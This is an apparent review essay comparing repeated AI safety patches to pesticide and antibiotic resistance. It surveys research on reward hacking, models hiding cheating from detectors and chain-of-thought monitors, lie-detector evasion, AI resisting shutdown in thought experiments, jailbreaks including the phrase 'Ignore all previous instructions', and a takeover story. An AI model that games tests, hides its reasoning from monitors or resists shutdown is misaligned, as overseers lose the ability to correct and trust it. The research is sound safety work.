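| Successive models | Candidate versions with different data or training | Versions that pass the tests and attract users | Developers reuse parameters, data and methods |
| Outside users attacking a model | Wordings and tricks | Those that get past the safeguards | People copy and share them |

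Reinforcement learning within a single model can follow much the same arithmetic as the spread of resistance. In an idealised version, each round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*r*), where *r* is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The odds of one behaviour against another therefore change by a fixed factor each round, as the odds of resistance do in the spread formula.

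Suppose a coding model fixes the code properly in 90% of its answers, edits the tests in 9% and returns memorised outputs in 1%. Proper fixes score 0.5 on average because some of them fail, while both tricks score 1. If the developers don't intervene, the two tricks eventually replace proper fixes, and memorised outputs level off at 10% of answers because test-editing stays nine times as common. If the developers cut the score for test-editing to zero, memorised outputs become as common as proper fixes after about nine rounds and eventually make up nearly all the answers. Day and Read described this effect in infections as competitive release, in which a drug removes the bacteria that had been holding resistant ones back.

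The example leaves out the fact that changing a model's parameters in real training affects many behaviours at once, whereas killing an insect does not change its neighbours. Training against test-editing may also discourage memorised outputs, or it may encourage subtler cheating in general.

Developers also compare whole models and build the next generation from the best. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), named after the software that let diesel cars pass emissions tests, argues that developers across the field apply selection pressure when they keep adjusting models to published benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that testers are at a disadvantage, because a test has to hold up on every input while a deceptive model only has to pass the test. Secret tests reduce this disadvantage, since a model then has to behave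 well wherever a test might be.

The clearest case of an arms race is between AI developers and outside users. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 22 months users could override the standing instructions of OpenAI's models by writing "Ignore all previous instructions". Bloggers keep lists of such tricks (jailbreaks), and other language models can generate new ones. Defences take far more work to develop than jailbreaks and often fail against other kinds of attack. Jailbreaks also have nothing like a fitness cost, because people can remember them for years without using them.

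The attackers may be AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) compares how agents can pass on tricks through text, code and files to how plasmids carry resistance between bacteria. He warns that weak safeguards are like weak doses of an antibiotic, since an agent that repeatedly meets them without being contained can learn to get round them. He also suggests reserving some of the strongest models for monitoring, as doctors hold back certain antibiotics. Unlike bacteria, however, agents can plan ahead, so Chassang thinks insurgents are in some ways a better comparison.

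### Patches that move the fault elsewhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, calls a problem patch-resistant if it reappears in another form after most simple fixes. *Patch resistance*, an entry on the website Arbital, gives the example of a shutdown button. Programmers write a shutdown function, but the AI deletes it because it can achieve almost any goal more fully if it keeps running. When they penalise deleting the function, the AI writes a program that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalise running after a shutdown, it builds a second system to continue its work while it is off.

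Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern in which an AI chooses whatever scores highest by its current goal, the programmers penalise that choice, and the AI moves to the most similar option that escapes the penalty. In the entry's main example, an AI built to make people happy plans to give them heroin. After a series of penalties, it moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that the penalties don't list, and later to paying humans to administer the heroin.

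Suppose heroin scores 100 on the AI's measure of happiness, 50 similar schemes score between 95 and 99, and telling jokes scores 60. The programmers need 51 patches before jokes score highest. If the AI then becomes more capable and discovers a new scheme that scores 90, they need another patch. The main concern on Arbital is this last step, because an AI that has behaved well for a long time may stop after an upgrade, when it may also be harder to correct.

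The argument applies only when the AI is searching for ways to achieve something, there are too many similar options for the programmers to list, and the AI's measure of success differs from what people value. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses works because no other square is almost the centre. Chess programs don't need endless patches either, because the rules define winning exactly.

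Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, objected in a comment on the entry that reasonable people would not build a system to maximise a simple goal and then list exceptions. His objection fits the stage of training in which language models imitate good answers. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because a developer who adds a penalty for each new trick is changing the score in much the way Yudkowsky described.

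In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong proposed that an AI could learn from the patches it receives. If programmers tell a cleaning robot not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, it could infer that it should not break any. One reader added that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, which favours a rule about all vases over a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be a simpler rule than "do what people want". Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with his post, but whether the model learns the narrow rule or the general one is still the right question to ask about any patch.

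Even if faults keep reappearing, that alone does not make patching a treadmill, because the programmers with 51 patches have fewer bad options to worry about than at the start.

### Patches that hide the fault

Most engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that some patches prevent engineers from seeing what goes wrong. His example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also stop the program from reporting others. Wentworth thinks that training on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards answers in which the raters see no problem, whether or not there is one.

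Such training may remove the errors that raters notice and leave fewer but less visible ones, as a spray leaves resistant insects. Or it may turn visible errors into hidden ones, as the developers did with the error messages. The second outcome can leave people worse off than if nobody had intervened. It has no close counterpart in an orchard, because spraying does not turn a susceptible insect into a resistant one.

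Organisations create bad incentives like the executive's all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that earlier mistakes could not easily have killed everyone. He also mentions leaded petrol, whose harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use, so no short laboratory test would have revealed it. But governments did eventually recognise the harm and ban leaded petrol, which supports the other side, because slow discovery is fatal only if the damage cannot be undone.

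Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees with Wentworth that repeated correction would probably fail with a very powerful AI, but he doesn't think anyone can know this. He puts the risk of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what people want. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives about an 11% chance of success. The estimates are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the risks are independent.

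Harms expects an AI trained to accept correction to search its own thinking for bad intentions. Wentworth objected that training can reward an AI for appearing to do this, but can't directly reward the search. Harms compared the problem to finding out whether a pupil understands algebra. A pupil who passes harder and harder tests with the teacher out of the room probably does. Wentworth replied that people who rely on such indirect evidence are usually not measuring what they think they are. His doubts are more persuasive about motives than about abilities, because a pupil who behaves well in class may behave differently elsewhere, while solving every equation without help does show that a pupil can do algebra.

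Correction may also become harder as earlier corrections accumulate. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano (2021) imagines AI systems that run factories, investments and defence. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while making it look safe. People respond with penalties, satellites, extra cameras and auditors for the auditors.

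These fixes work for a long time. But AI systems gradually take over designing and building the sensors, and people no longer understand the factories that the sensors monitor. People can check one AI's report only by asking another AI. Eventually the AI systems seize or destroy the sensors, and no report shows it.

Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. In it, alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) is harder than he expected and the outcome is worse, although society also handles AI more competently than he expected. The story only partly fits the treadmill pattern, because the added checks make the system harder to understand, but an economy run by machines would probably have become hard to understand anyway.

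### How quickly could hidden faults build up?

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) built two toy models of what they call alignment drift. In these models, an AI that starts out aligned goes through many changes, and its developers keep correcting it with imperfect detectors that never improve.

The first model starts with 10,000 aligned agents, which differ in how likely they are to become misaligned and how easily detectors can then catch them. Developers remove the ones they catch. Alignment falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowers it about as much as going from 10 to 100.

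Drift slows because selection also favours stable agents. After 100 steps, most agents that usually drift within ten have already done so, and those still aligned are mainly ones that take 100 steps or more. The chance of drifting at each step therefore falls roughly as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. If 2%/*t* of the population drifts undetected in step *t* (2% in the first step, 1% in the second), the total is about 6% after 10 steps, 10% after 100 and 15% after 1,000.

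How much misalignment builds up depends on the starting population. When Clymer and colleagues made very stable agents rarer in another run, more misalignment built up before the drift slowed. Nobody knows which run real AI systems would resemble.

Their second model replaces the population with a single AI and uses gradient descent, the method that adjusts a real model's parameters a little at a time to improve its score. This AI has only four parameters, which stand for its capability, its alignment, the detector's bias and the detector's noisiness. Training rewards capability and a high reading from the detector, and an occasional random penalty pushes alignment down. Without noise, the reading is:

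detector reading = min(1, alignment + bias)

Suppose alignment starts at 1 and bias at 0, and a push lowers alignment to 0.9. The detector's reading also falls to 0.9, so training acts to raise it again. Because alignment and bias affect the reading equally, each rises by 0.05. The reading is then back at 1, but alignment is only 0.95. After ten such rounds, alignment is 0.5 and the reading is still 1. Noise makes this worse, because extra bias protects the score from random dips in the reading.

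When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for biasing the detector to their toy model, alignment no longer fell to zero, and a high enough penalty kept the AI aligned. The penalty resembles a fitness cost in biology. A real model might face one if fooling a lie detector meant distorting internal information that it also needs for writing code. The outcome depends heavily on the size of this penalty, which can't be determined from a toy model.

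Clymer and colleagues guess that their drift hypothesis will prove either inaccurate or unproblematic. One of their reasons is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning was mostly benign even though its developer had not trained it to be harmless or honest. Their small experiment gave mixed results. They also note that random changes are unlikely to produce either alignment or misalignment that escapes every detector, because both are narrow targets. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if there were many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and they know of no test of that.

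### Successive models under fixed and changing tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates generations of models, each represented as a set of beliefs. Each belief has a test signal, which measures how good it looks to evaluators, and a true value, which measures how much good it does. A belief is deceptive if its test signal is positive and its true value is negative.

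Models with better test scores get more copies in the next generation. The number of copies is proportional to exp(*βF*), where *F* is the model's score and *β* is the strength of selection. If two models' scores differ by 0.1, the better one gets about 1.1 times as many copies when *β* is 1 and 4.5 times as many when *β* is 15.

Eicher's main simulations draw beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs look good and have good effects, neutral ones are mediocre on both measures, and harmful ones look as good as the benign ones. When 10% of the starting beliefs came from the harmful cluster, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end under a fixed test. The test could do little to prevent this because it removed beliefs with low signals, and the benign and harmful clusters had the same average signal.

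The increase is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 10% includes only beliefs drawn from the harmful cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including any from the other clusters. When the harmful cluster supplied half the beliefs, the final figure was only 55%.

In later simulations, Eicher let copies acquire random new beliefs, much as a developer might change a model's training data. Under the strongest selection, this raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But the models' true value fell slightly as selection became stronger.

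Eicher then added new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, but these did not help by themselves, and true value fell. Evaluators who became better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points compared with the standard case, but test scores also fell. Combining better evaluators, new questions and random new beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. Eicher did not test these changes in pairs, so it is unclear how much the new questions contributed. A new test that fails to distinguish the same beliefs may be no more useful than a new pesticide to which pests are already cross-resistant.

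AI systems could also get worse without any patches. In Chassang's simulation, 100 AI agents grow hops and barley, trade to make beer, and choose how much beer to give to humans. Giving beer away leaves less for expansion, so generous agents spread more slowly and giving declines. Rules against trading with selfish agents slow the decline but don't stop it, even in the version that works best, which relaxes the rules when giving is low. Developers who saw a similar decline after a series of patches might wrongly blame the patches.

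### Editing a model instead of culling a population

Some specialists have become more optimistic that current methods will be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. A well-informed researcher's change of mind matters, but less than the reasons for expecting patches to work.

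One reason the comparison may fail is that people direct AI development. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent planners guide it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose docile animals. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), however, Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and says it works in software too.

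Developers have more control than breeders in some respects. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent calculates how to change each parameter to improve the model's training score. A language model can also learn from text what people mean by honesty, a concept that breeding could not give a dog. Developers can therefore try to teach a model a general rule instead of removing bad behaviours one at a time.

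This precision helps only if the score is right. In Clymer and colleagues' second model, gradient descent raises the detector's bias as readily as it raises alignment, and it doesn't depend on a chance mutation to do so. Breeders also had an easier job in one respect, because they usually found out soon enough if a dog bit people. The domestication argument is therefore more convincing for faults that people will notice in ordinary use.

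### Keeping old models and old tests

Probably the best reason to expect patching to go better than spraying is that developers can restore an old copy of a model and keep every test they have written. If the twentieth patch brings back a fault that the third one removed, the old test can catch it, and developers can return to the nineteenth version. A new model that gets past one old test must still pass the others, much as the pink bollworm in Arizona faced Bt cotton and sterile moths at the same time.

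However, the nineteenth version still contains the fault that the twentieth patch was meant to remove, and customers may not accept going back to an older, less capable model. Old tests also become less informative if developers use them in training, and may not reveal new kinds of fault.

Developers also cannot undo what people have learned, so users who know a jailbreak can try it on every later model. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* notes that the text used to train new models already contains much about deception, monitoring and safety tests. Training may therefore give a new model information about detectors before anyone uses one on it, much as Georghiou thought most pests already carried protective genes.

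### Is AI safety like aviation safety?

The economics blogger Decker argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* that aviation became safer through a long series of patches. Engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash, but if metal fatigue destroys an engine, regulators require inspections for it. Engineers also test parts and build in backups before anything goes wrong. Decker expects the same approach to work for AI and doubts that researchers can learn much about systems that don't exist yet.

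Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that aircraft do not try to deceive their inspectors. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on the test. They also looked for ways to hide the cheating from the scoring program. Alexander argues that if developers reward success and punish only the cheating they catch, a model may learn not to get caught.

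Some details of the incident weaken Alexander's argument. The agents hid from the scoring program but did little to hide from people. Some of their tasks were also impossible, a mistake that developers could avoid in future. Alexander also acknowledges research suggesting that cheating learned in this kind of training doesn't immediately spread to very different situations.

Aviation is still a good guide to many AI faults. Metal does not fatigue differently because someone inspects it, and a model that gets a date wrong gains nothing if the mistake goes unnoticed. Cheating, however, can raise a model's score for as long as the detector misses it. Patching could therefore work well for factual errors and badly for cheating, even in the same model.

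Computer security is a closer precedent than pesticide or antibiotic resistance when people actively look for ways around a fix. Programmers spent decades patching memory errors in programs written in languages such as C, which let faulty code write outside the memory set aside for it. These errors still account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, according to Williams-King and colleagues. Languages such as Rust and Python prevent most of them by design, so programmers who use those languages can largely avoid the cycle of attacks and patches.

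Williams-King and colleagues want a similar redesign for AI. A language model receives its developers' instructions and its users' text as one stream, with no strict boundary between them, so a user's message can pass for a developer's instruction. The researchers expect attackers to keep winning until developers find more principled defences. They describe several research proposals, including systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, but developers can't yet switch to any of these the way programmers can switch from C to Rust.

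## Experiments that patch AI models and measure what follows

Developers will keep patching their existing models until they have a redesign as thorough as the move from C to Rust. Several teams have measured the effects of these patches. A patch can target either the sign developers use to recognise a failure or the cause of the failure. For example, if a coding model tends to write certain words when it cheats, developers can penalise those words or penalise the cheating itself, which is copying the expected answers. Both patches may look equally successful at first.

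### Closing one loophole after another

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like a pesticide treadmill in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a language model to find profitable strategies under a set of regulations, added a rule to close each loophole it found, and kept training it.

The researchers built 72 simulated environments. Of these, 32 use real regulations, such as American rules on insider trading and bankruptcy, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Another 20 use invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those same regulations to fictional worlds.

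In each round, the model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and every patch so far, then writes several plans. A second language model works out what actions each plan involves, simulates the consequences and scores them. A plan that breaks a rule earns nothing. Any other plan earns:

reward = *e* + *q*

Here *q* is the plan's rank among the plans in its batch, from 0 to 1, and *e* is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise. A mediocre legal plan might get a reward of 0.7, and a record-breaking one up to 2. After each round of training, a new rule forbids each successful loophole. Nobody asks the model to look for loopholes, but it gets the most reward by finding ones that the latest rules don't cover. The loop works somewhat like the morbidostat, which raised the dose of an antibiotic as bacteria became resistant.

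In the historical environments, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed. Four other models found 46–52%. Training explains only part of this result, because the original model found 54% when Liu and colleagues collected the same number of plans from it without training it or adding rules. When they added rules but did not train it, it found only 43%. These loopholes are public knowledge, so many were probably described in the model's original training data. In the fictional worlds, where that data should help less, the trained model found 52% of the planted loopholes and the untrained model found 61%.

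The 61% may also be too high, because one broad plan can count towards many loopholes. A single plan for buying cheap air tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment. A language model did the matching, and it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 cases.

In the drug-patent environment, the order of discovery followed history. The first rule closed a loophole that let companies hold back generic drugs with repeated 30-month delays, a practice Congress restricted in 2003. The next rules limited payments to generic manufacturers for delaying their products, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later rules resembled bills that Congress had still not passed by 2026.

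Liu and colleagues then ran five historical environments for 100 rounds instead of ten.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

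Loopholes kept accumulating, but none of the later ones beat scores the model had reached by round 50. In four environments, no plan passed in the last round, probably because each one broke an accumulated rule or was malformed. If so, the rules had become hard for even an honest plan to satisfy.

Many later plans also kept the old loophole and described it in more compliant language. Liu and colleagues found this with drug patents and credit cards. They explain that many of the new rules banned a visible feature of a plan but not the mechanism that made it profitable. The patches therefore moved the failure and sometimes hid it.

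A treadmill makes later failures more likely, harder to detect or harder to correct. We can't tell whether the rules made loopholes more likely, because Liu and colleagues did not train another copy for 100 rounds without adding rules. Loopholes probably became harder to detect, but the evidence is a reading of examples, not a count of how many a detector caught at each stage. When the researchers asked the model to criticise its own plans, it flagged 37% of the loopholes, but they don't break this figure down by round. The best evidence of a treadmill is that dozens of rules failed to remove the underlying mechanism in two environments.

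Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real economic damage. Their simulator simplifies how institutions work, and the historical amendments don't cover every possible loophole. They didn't test closed frontier models, or defences that rely on human reviewers or on monitoring after release.

### Penalties for cheating in code

When Liu and colleagues made the penalties up to 20 times as large, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. The penalties applied to bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and a good loophole avoids those outcomes, much as an insect survives a stronger pesticide that never reaches it.

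In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) penalised the cheating itself. They trained a small language model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing a set of visible tests. It could pass by solving the problem or by writing the expected answers into its code. Without a penalty, 82–91% of its passing solutions were cheats. Ordinary use would produce far fewer cheats, because the instructions told the model to pass by any means and named the shortcut. An earlier version of the instructions that did not mention the shortcut produced no cheating in 160 attempts.

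Their main detector reads the numbers the model computes internally as it writes code. They trained it to recognise both successful and failed attempts to cheat, because detectors trained only on successful cheats often missed failed ones. With a strong penalty based on this detector, cheats fell to 1–5% of passing solutions on new problems. Honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%, though only a little over half of these also passed hidden tests.

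A penalty based on word frequencies in the code looked almost as good at first, but between training steps 121 and 240, 46% of the passing solutions in training were cheats. Given one cheat and one honest solution, the penalty's detector originally rated the cheat as more suspicious about 96% of the time, but only 14% of the time by step 240. Jiang and colleagues also compared the penalties on new problems.

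| What the penalty measured | Cheats among passing solutions, steps 20–120 | Cheats among passing solutions, steps 140–240 | Honest passes per attempt, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 4.7% | 19.8% | 14.6% |
| Structural features of the code | 2.5% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| The model's internal states | 1.5% | 0.5% | 24.5% |

Penalties on text can work, not just penalties on internal states. The structural detector reads only the finished code, yet its penalty held up well. It checks for features that this kind of cheating can't easily do without, such as the tests' expected answers appearing in the program. The other detector relied on many words that merely tended to accompany cheating, so the model could drop them and go on cheating.

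Even the word-based penalty did not always fail. Most of the later cheats came from a few training runs, and the 95% interval around the 19.8% figure runs from 0.5% to 48%. Cheating also remained less common than with no penalty, but the patch hid the cheating that was left. The word-based detector gave 339 of the 344 cheats in the later stage a score below one half, so a developer who relied on it would have seen almost no cheating. Google reported a similar problem in October 2026, after it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. In the experiment, the remaining cheating was probably not much harder to correct, because the internal-state detector, which was not used in training with the word-based penalty, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

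The size of the penalty also mattered. Jiang and colleagues gave a solution 1 point for passing, then subtracted the detector's score multiplied by a weight. In one set of runs with a weight of 0.5, the detector gave cheats an average score of 0.88 and failed solutions 0.16. A successful cheat therefore earned 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while a failed solution earned −0.08. Some of these problems had faulty tests that no honest solution could pass, so cheating remained the best choice there, and 81% of passing solutions were cheats. With a weight of 10 and the same detector scores, the cheat would earn −7.8 and the failed solution −1.6. Cheating persisted at the low weight because the penalty was too small, not because the model had become resistant to the detector, which still recognised the cheats almost perfectly.

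A strong penalty can also do damage. Jiang and colleagues tried another detector, which read the model's internal states after they asked it whether it had responded truthfully. The first version flagged much honest code as suspicious. After 360 steps the model had stopped cheating, but 90% of its attempts contained no solution, and only 2% were honest passes. Counting only cheats would have missed this failure. A version of the detector trained on more complete labels avoided it.

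### When training with a lie detector produces honesty

When a model cheats in code, reviewers can inspect the program, but a lie can look just like a true answer. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) considered a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, while expensive ones can recognise lies. The developer uses a lie detector to choose which answers to send to the expensive reviewers.

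Cundy and Gleave created about 65,000 conversations, each with some background facts, a question, a true answer and a false one. In place of real reviewers they used fixed scores of 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. If the detector catches a share *p* of lies, the average lie earns:

2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

Telling the truth earns 1, so a model that couldn't predict which lies the detector would miss should prefer the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But models that learned by trying out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, because they had learned to tell the kind it missed. With a detector that caught 95%, one such model lied only 8% of the time. The high-dose/refuge strategy is similarly sensitive to small gaps in the dose.

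Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, without trying out their own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. They had far less opportunity to find lies that the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave also kept a model honest while it tried out its own answers, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies, by strongly penalising it for moving away from an honest earlier version. This restriction may be hard to keep, because developers of reasoning models have been loosening it.

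The patch removed most of the lying when the detector was accurate but hid it when the detector was weaker, much as training raised the detector's bias in Clymer and colleagues' toy model. The remaining lies were harder to detect, but the detector still gave many of them higher suspicion scores than true answers, so a stricter setting would have caught more of them while raising more false alarms. The detector probably did not make lying more common, since without one the cheap reviewers would have rewarded every convincing lie. Cundy and Gleave did not try a second patch, so the experiment can't show whether the model had become harder to correct.

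The experiments used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Detectors tend to become more accurate with larger models, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Safety training that works only in familiar settings

Developers can hide a failure even without training against a detector, if they train and test a model in the same narrow range of situations. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. They then gave it standard safety training using chat conversations. After that, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was more effective.

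In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in smaller experiments. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, to write code with security flaws. Earlier research had shown that this training can make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. After further training on up to 10,000 examples of good chat answers, the models could pass the standard tests, but they gave harmful answers again when a question contained a cue that resembled the coding tasks.

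Mixing the good and bad examples together produced the same result. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples, GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers to at most about 2% of the standard questions, but to 31% of the same questions with a coding cue. For GPT-4o, the figures were below 0.4% without the cue and 22% with it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions but gave some to questions about the sea, even though those questions had nothing to do with cooking fish.

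As another remedy, MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that cheating against people's wishes teaches a model to disregard those wishes more generally, while cheating with permission does not. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same effect in separate experiments, where models trained with this permission scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that never learned to cheat.

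Removing the permission may also stop the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly every time while their training instructions contained an added sentence pointing to the loophole, and almost never after researchers removed it. But removing the exact sentence is an easy test. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, instructions that merely resembled the permission could bring back the harmful answers, even if they meant the opposite. This effect was weaker when models learned from their own answers or from examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how models were trained at Anthropic.

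Reframing addresses a cause more directly than chat training does, because it changes what the model learns from cheating instead of correcting the results afterwards. Neither appears to make misbehaviour more common than in an unpatched model. Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies they tested usually reduced it even when the cue was present. But the remaining failures are now harder to detect, because a developer has to guess the cue before a test can reveal them. They are probably also harder to correct, since the next patch needs examples of the failure.

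### Patches that must pass several tests

A patch is less likely to work in only one situation if it has to succeed in several. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and try out patches for ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five sets of test questions that they could not see. Chen and colleagues also held out another test that the agents knew nothing about.

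They scored each patch on each test by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. They then combined the results across tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a patch that left even one test unimproved received zero overall.

For all ten failures, the model did better on the held-out test with the top-scoring patch than without it. The best patches also reduced almost every failure in longer conversations with an AI auditor, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Of the 1,601 patches the agents proposed, 39 involved cheating, usually by resubmitting an unchanged patch in the hope that it would score higher by chance. None of these was among the patches that Chen and colleagues reported as best.

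Patches tuned to a single test carried over poorly to other tests of the same failure. In one experiment, the agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing. Their best patch closed 71% of the gap on the test they had used. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection test and widened the gap by 12% on a third. Patches tuned to one jailbreak test also brought almost no average improvement on other jailbreak tests. Using several tests at once is rather like combining drugs, because a superficial change that passes one test will probably fail another.

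The best patch against deception targeted a cause. Some models know a fact but contradict it when a user presses them or inserts a false claim. Training such a model to ignore whatever the user adds might also make it ignore reasonable requests, such as one about the format of an answer. The agents' patch used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could succeed only by responding to whether the statement was true. This patch closed 82% of the gap.

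The agents also found that a model can look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. Reducing one did not measurably worsen another, but the highest-scoring patch, at 48 points, made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best patch without this problem scored 22. The researchers had included a check for needless refusals from the start. Without it, they would have replaced one failure with another, as cotton growers did when they replaced the boll weevil with the bollworm.

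Their checks on other abilities were weaker. Instruction-following scores fell after all ten main patches, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. The check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but could not rule out a smaller, real loss.

Patches that scored higher on the agents' tests did not always make the model behave better elsewhere. The auditor rated the unpatched model 7.5 for deception, on a scale where 10 is worst. A patch from the middle of the agents' rankings lowered this to 5.4, while the top-ranked patch lowered it to 5.7. This difference could be due to chance, but the extra work on the test scores brought no visible gain in the audit.

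On tests that the agents had not used, these patches removed part of each failure and made none of the ten more likely. In the larger runs, Chen and colleagues also rejected any patch that made a model more likely to notice that someone was testing it, which guards against one way for failures to become harder to detect. But the main experiments compared the original model with a version that had a single patch, not a series of them, so they can't show whether the tenth patch would be harder to find than the first. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where cheating may again earn a higher score.

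## Observations from AI companies and outside testers

Researchers in those experiments chose what to penalise, whereas Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports the accident, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and was not part of any model that Google put into use.

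Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common.

The 61% fall probably came partly from the model using fewer telltale words about the shortcuts it still mentioned. A 61% fall in the number of shortcuts it mentioned wouldn't fit the other two figures. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them, a 61% fall would leave about 35 that it mentioned. If those were 63.6% of the total, the total would have fallen to about 55, yet the solutions showed more signs of hacking.

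The second figure is the share of hacks that went unmentioned, so it can rise whether hacking becomes more or less common. If there had been 100 hacks both before and after, the number unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 36. If the total had fallen from 100 to 50, the number unmentioned would still have risen to 18. The solution features suggest, but only indirectly, that hacking became more common, and reinforcement learning can make hacking more common even without such a penalty.

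Google also did a comparison run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model hide its shortcuts, but not that it made the model take more of them.

The concealment matters because reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the best ways to catch cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning did much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

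### Ten years of defending image classifiers

Google discovered the problem because it measured what the penalty had done. Researchers in another branch of AI spent a decade publishing fixes that often had not been tested well enough. Image classifiers, which are programs that identify what a picture shows, can be badly wrong when a picture is changed in ways too small for people to notice. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a picture of a cat that a classifier recognised with 88% confidence. After such a change, the classifier was 99% confident that the picture showed guacamole.

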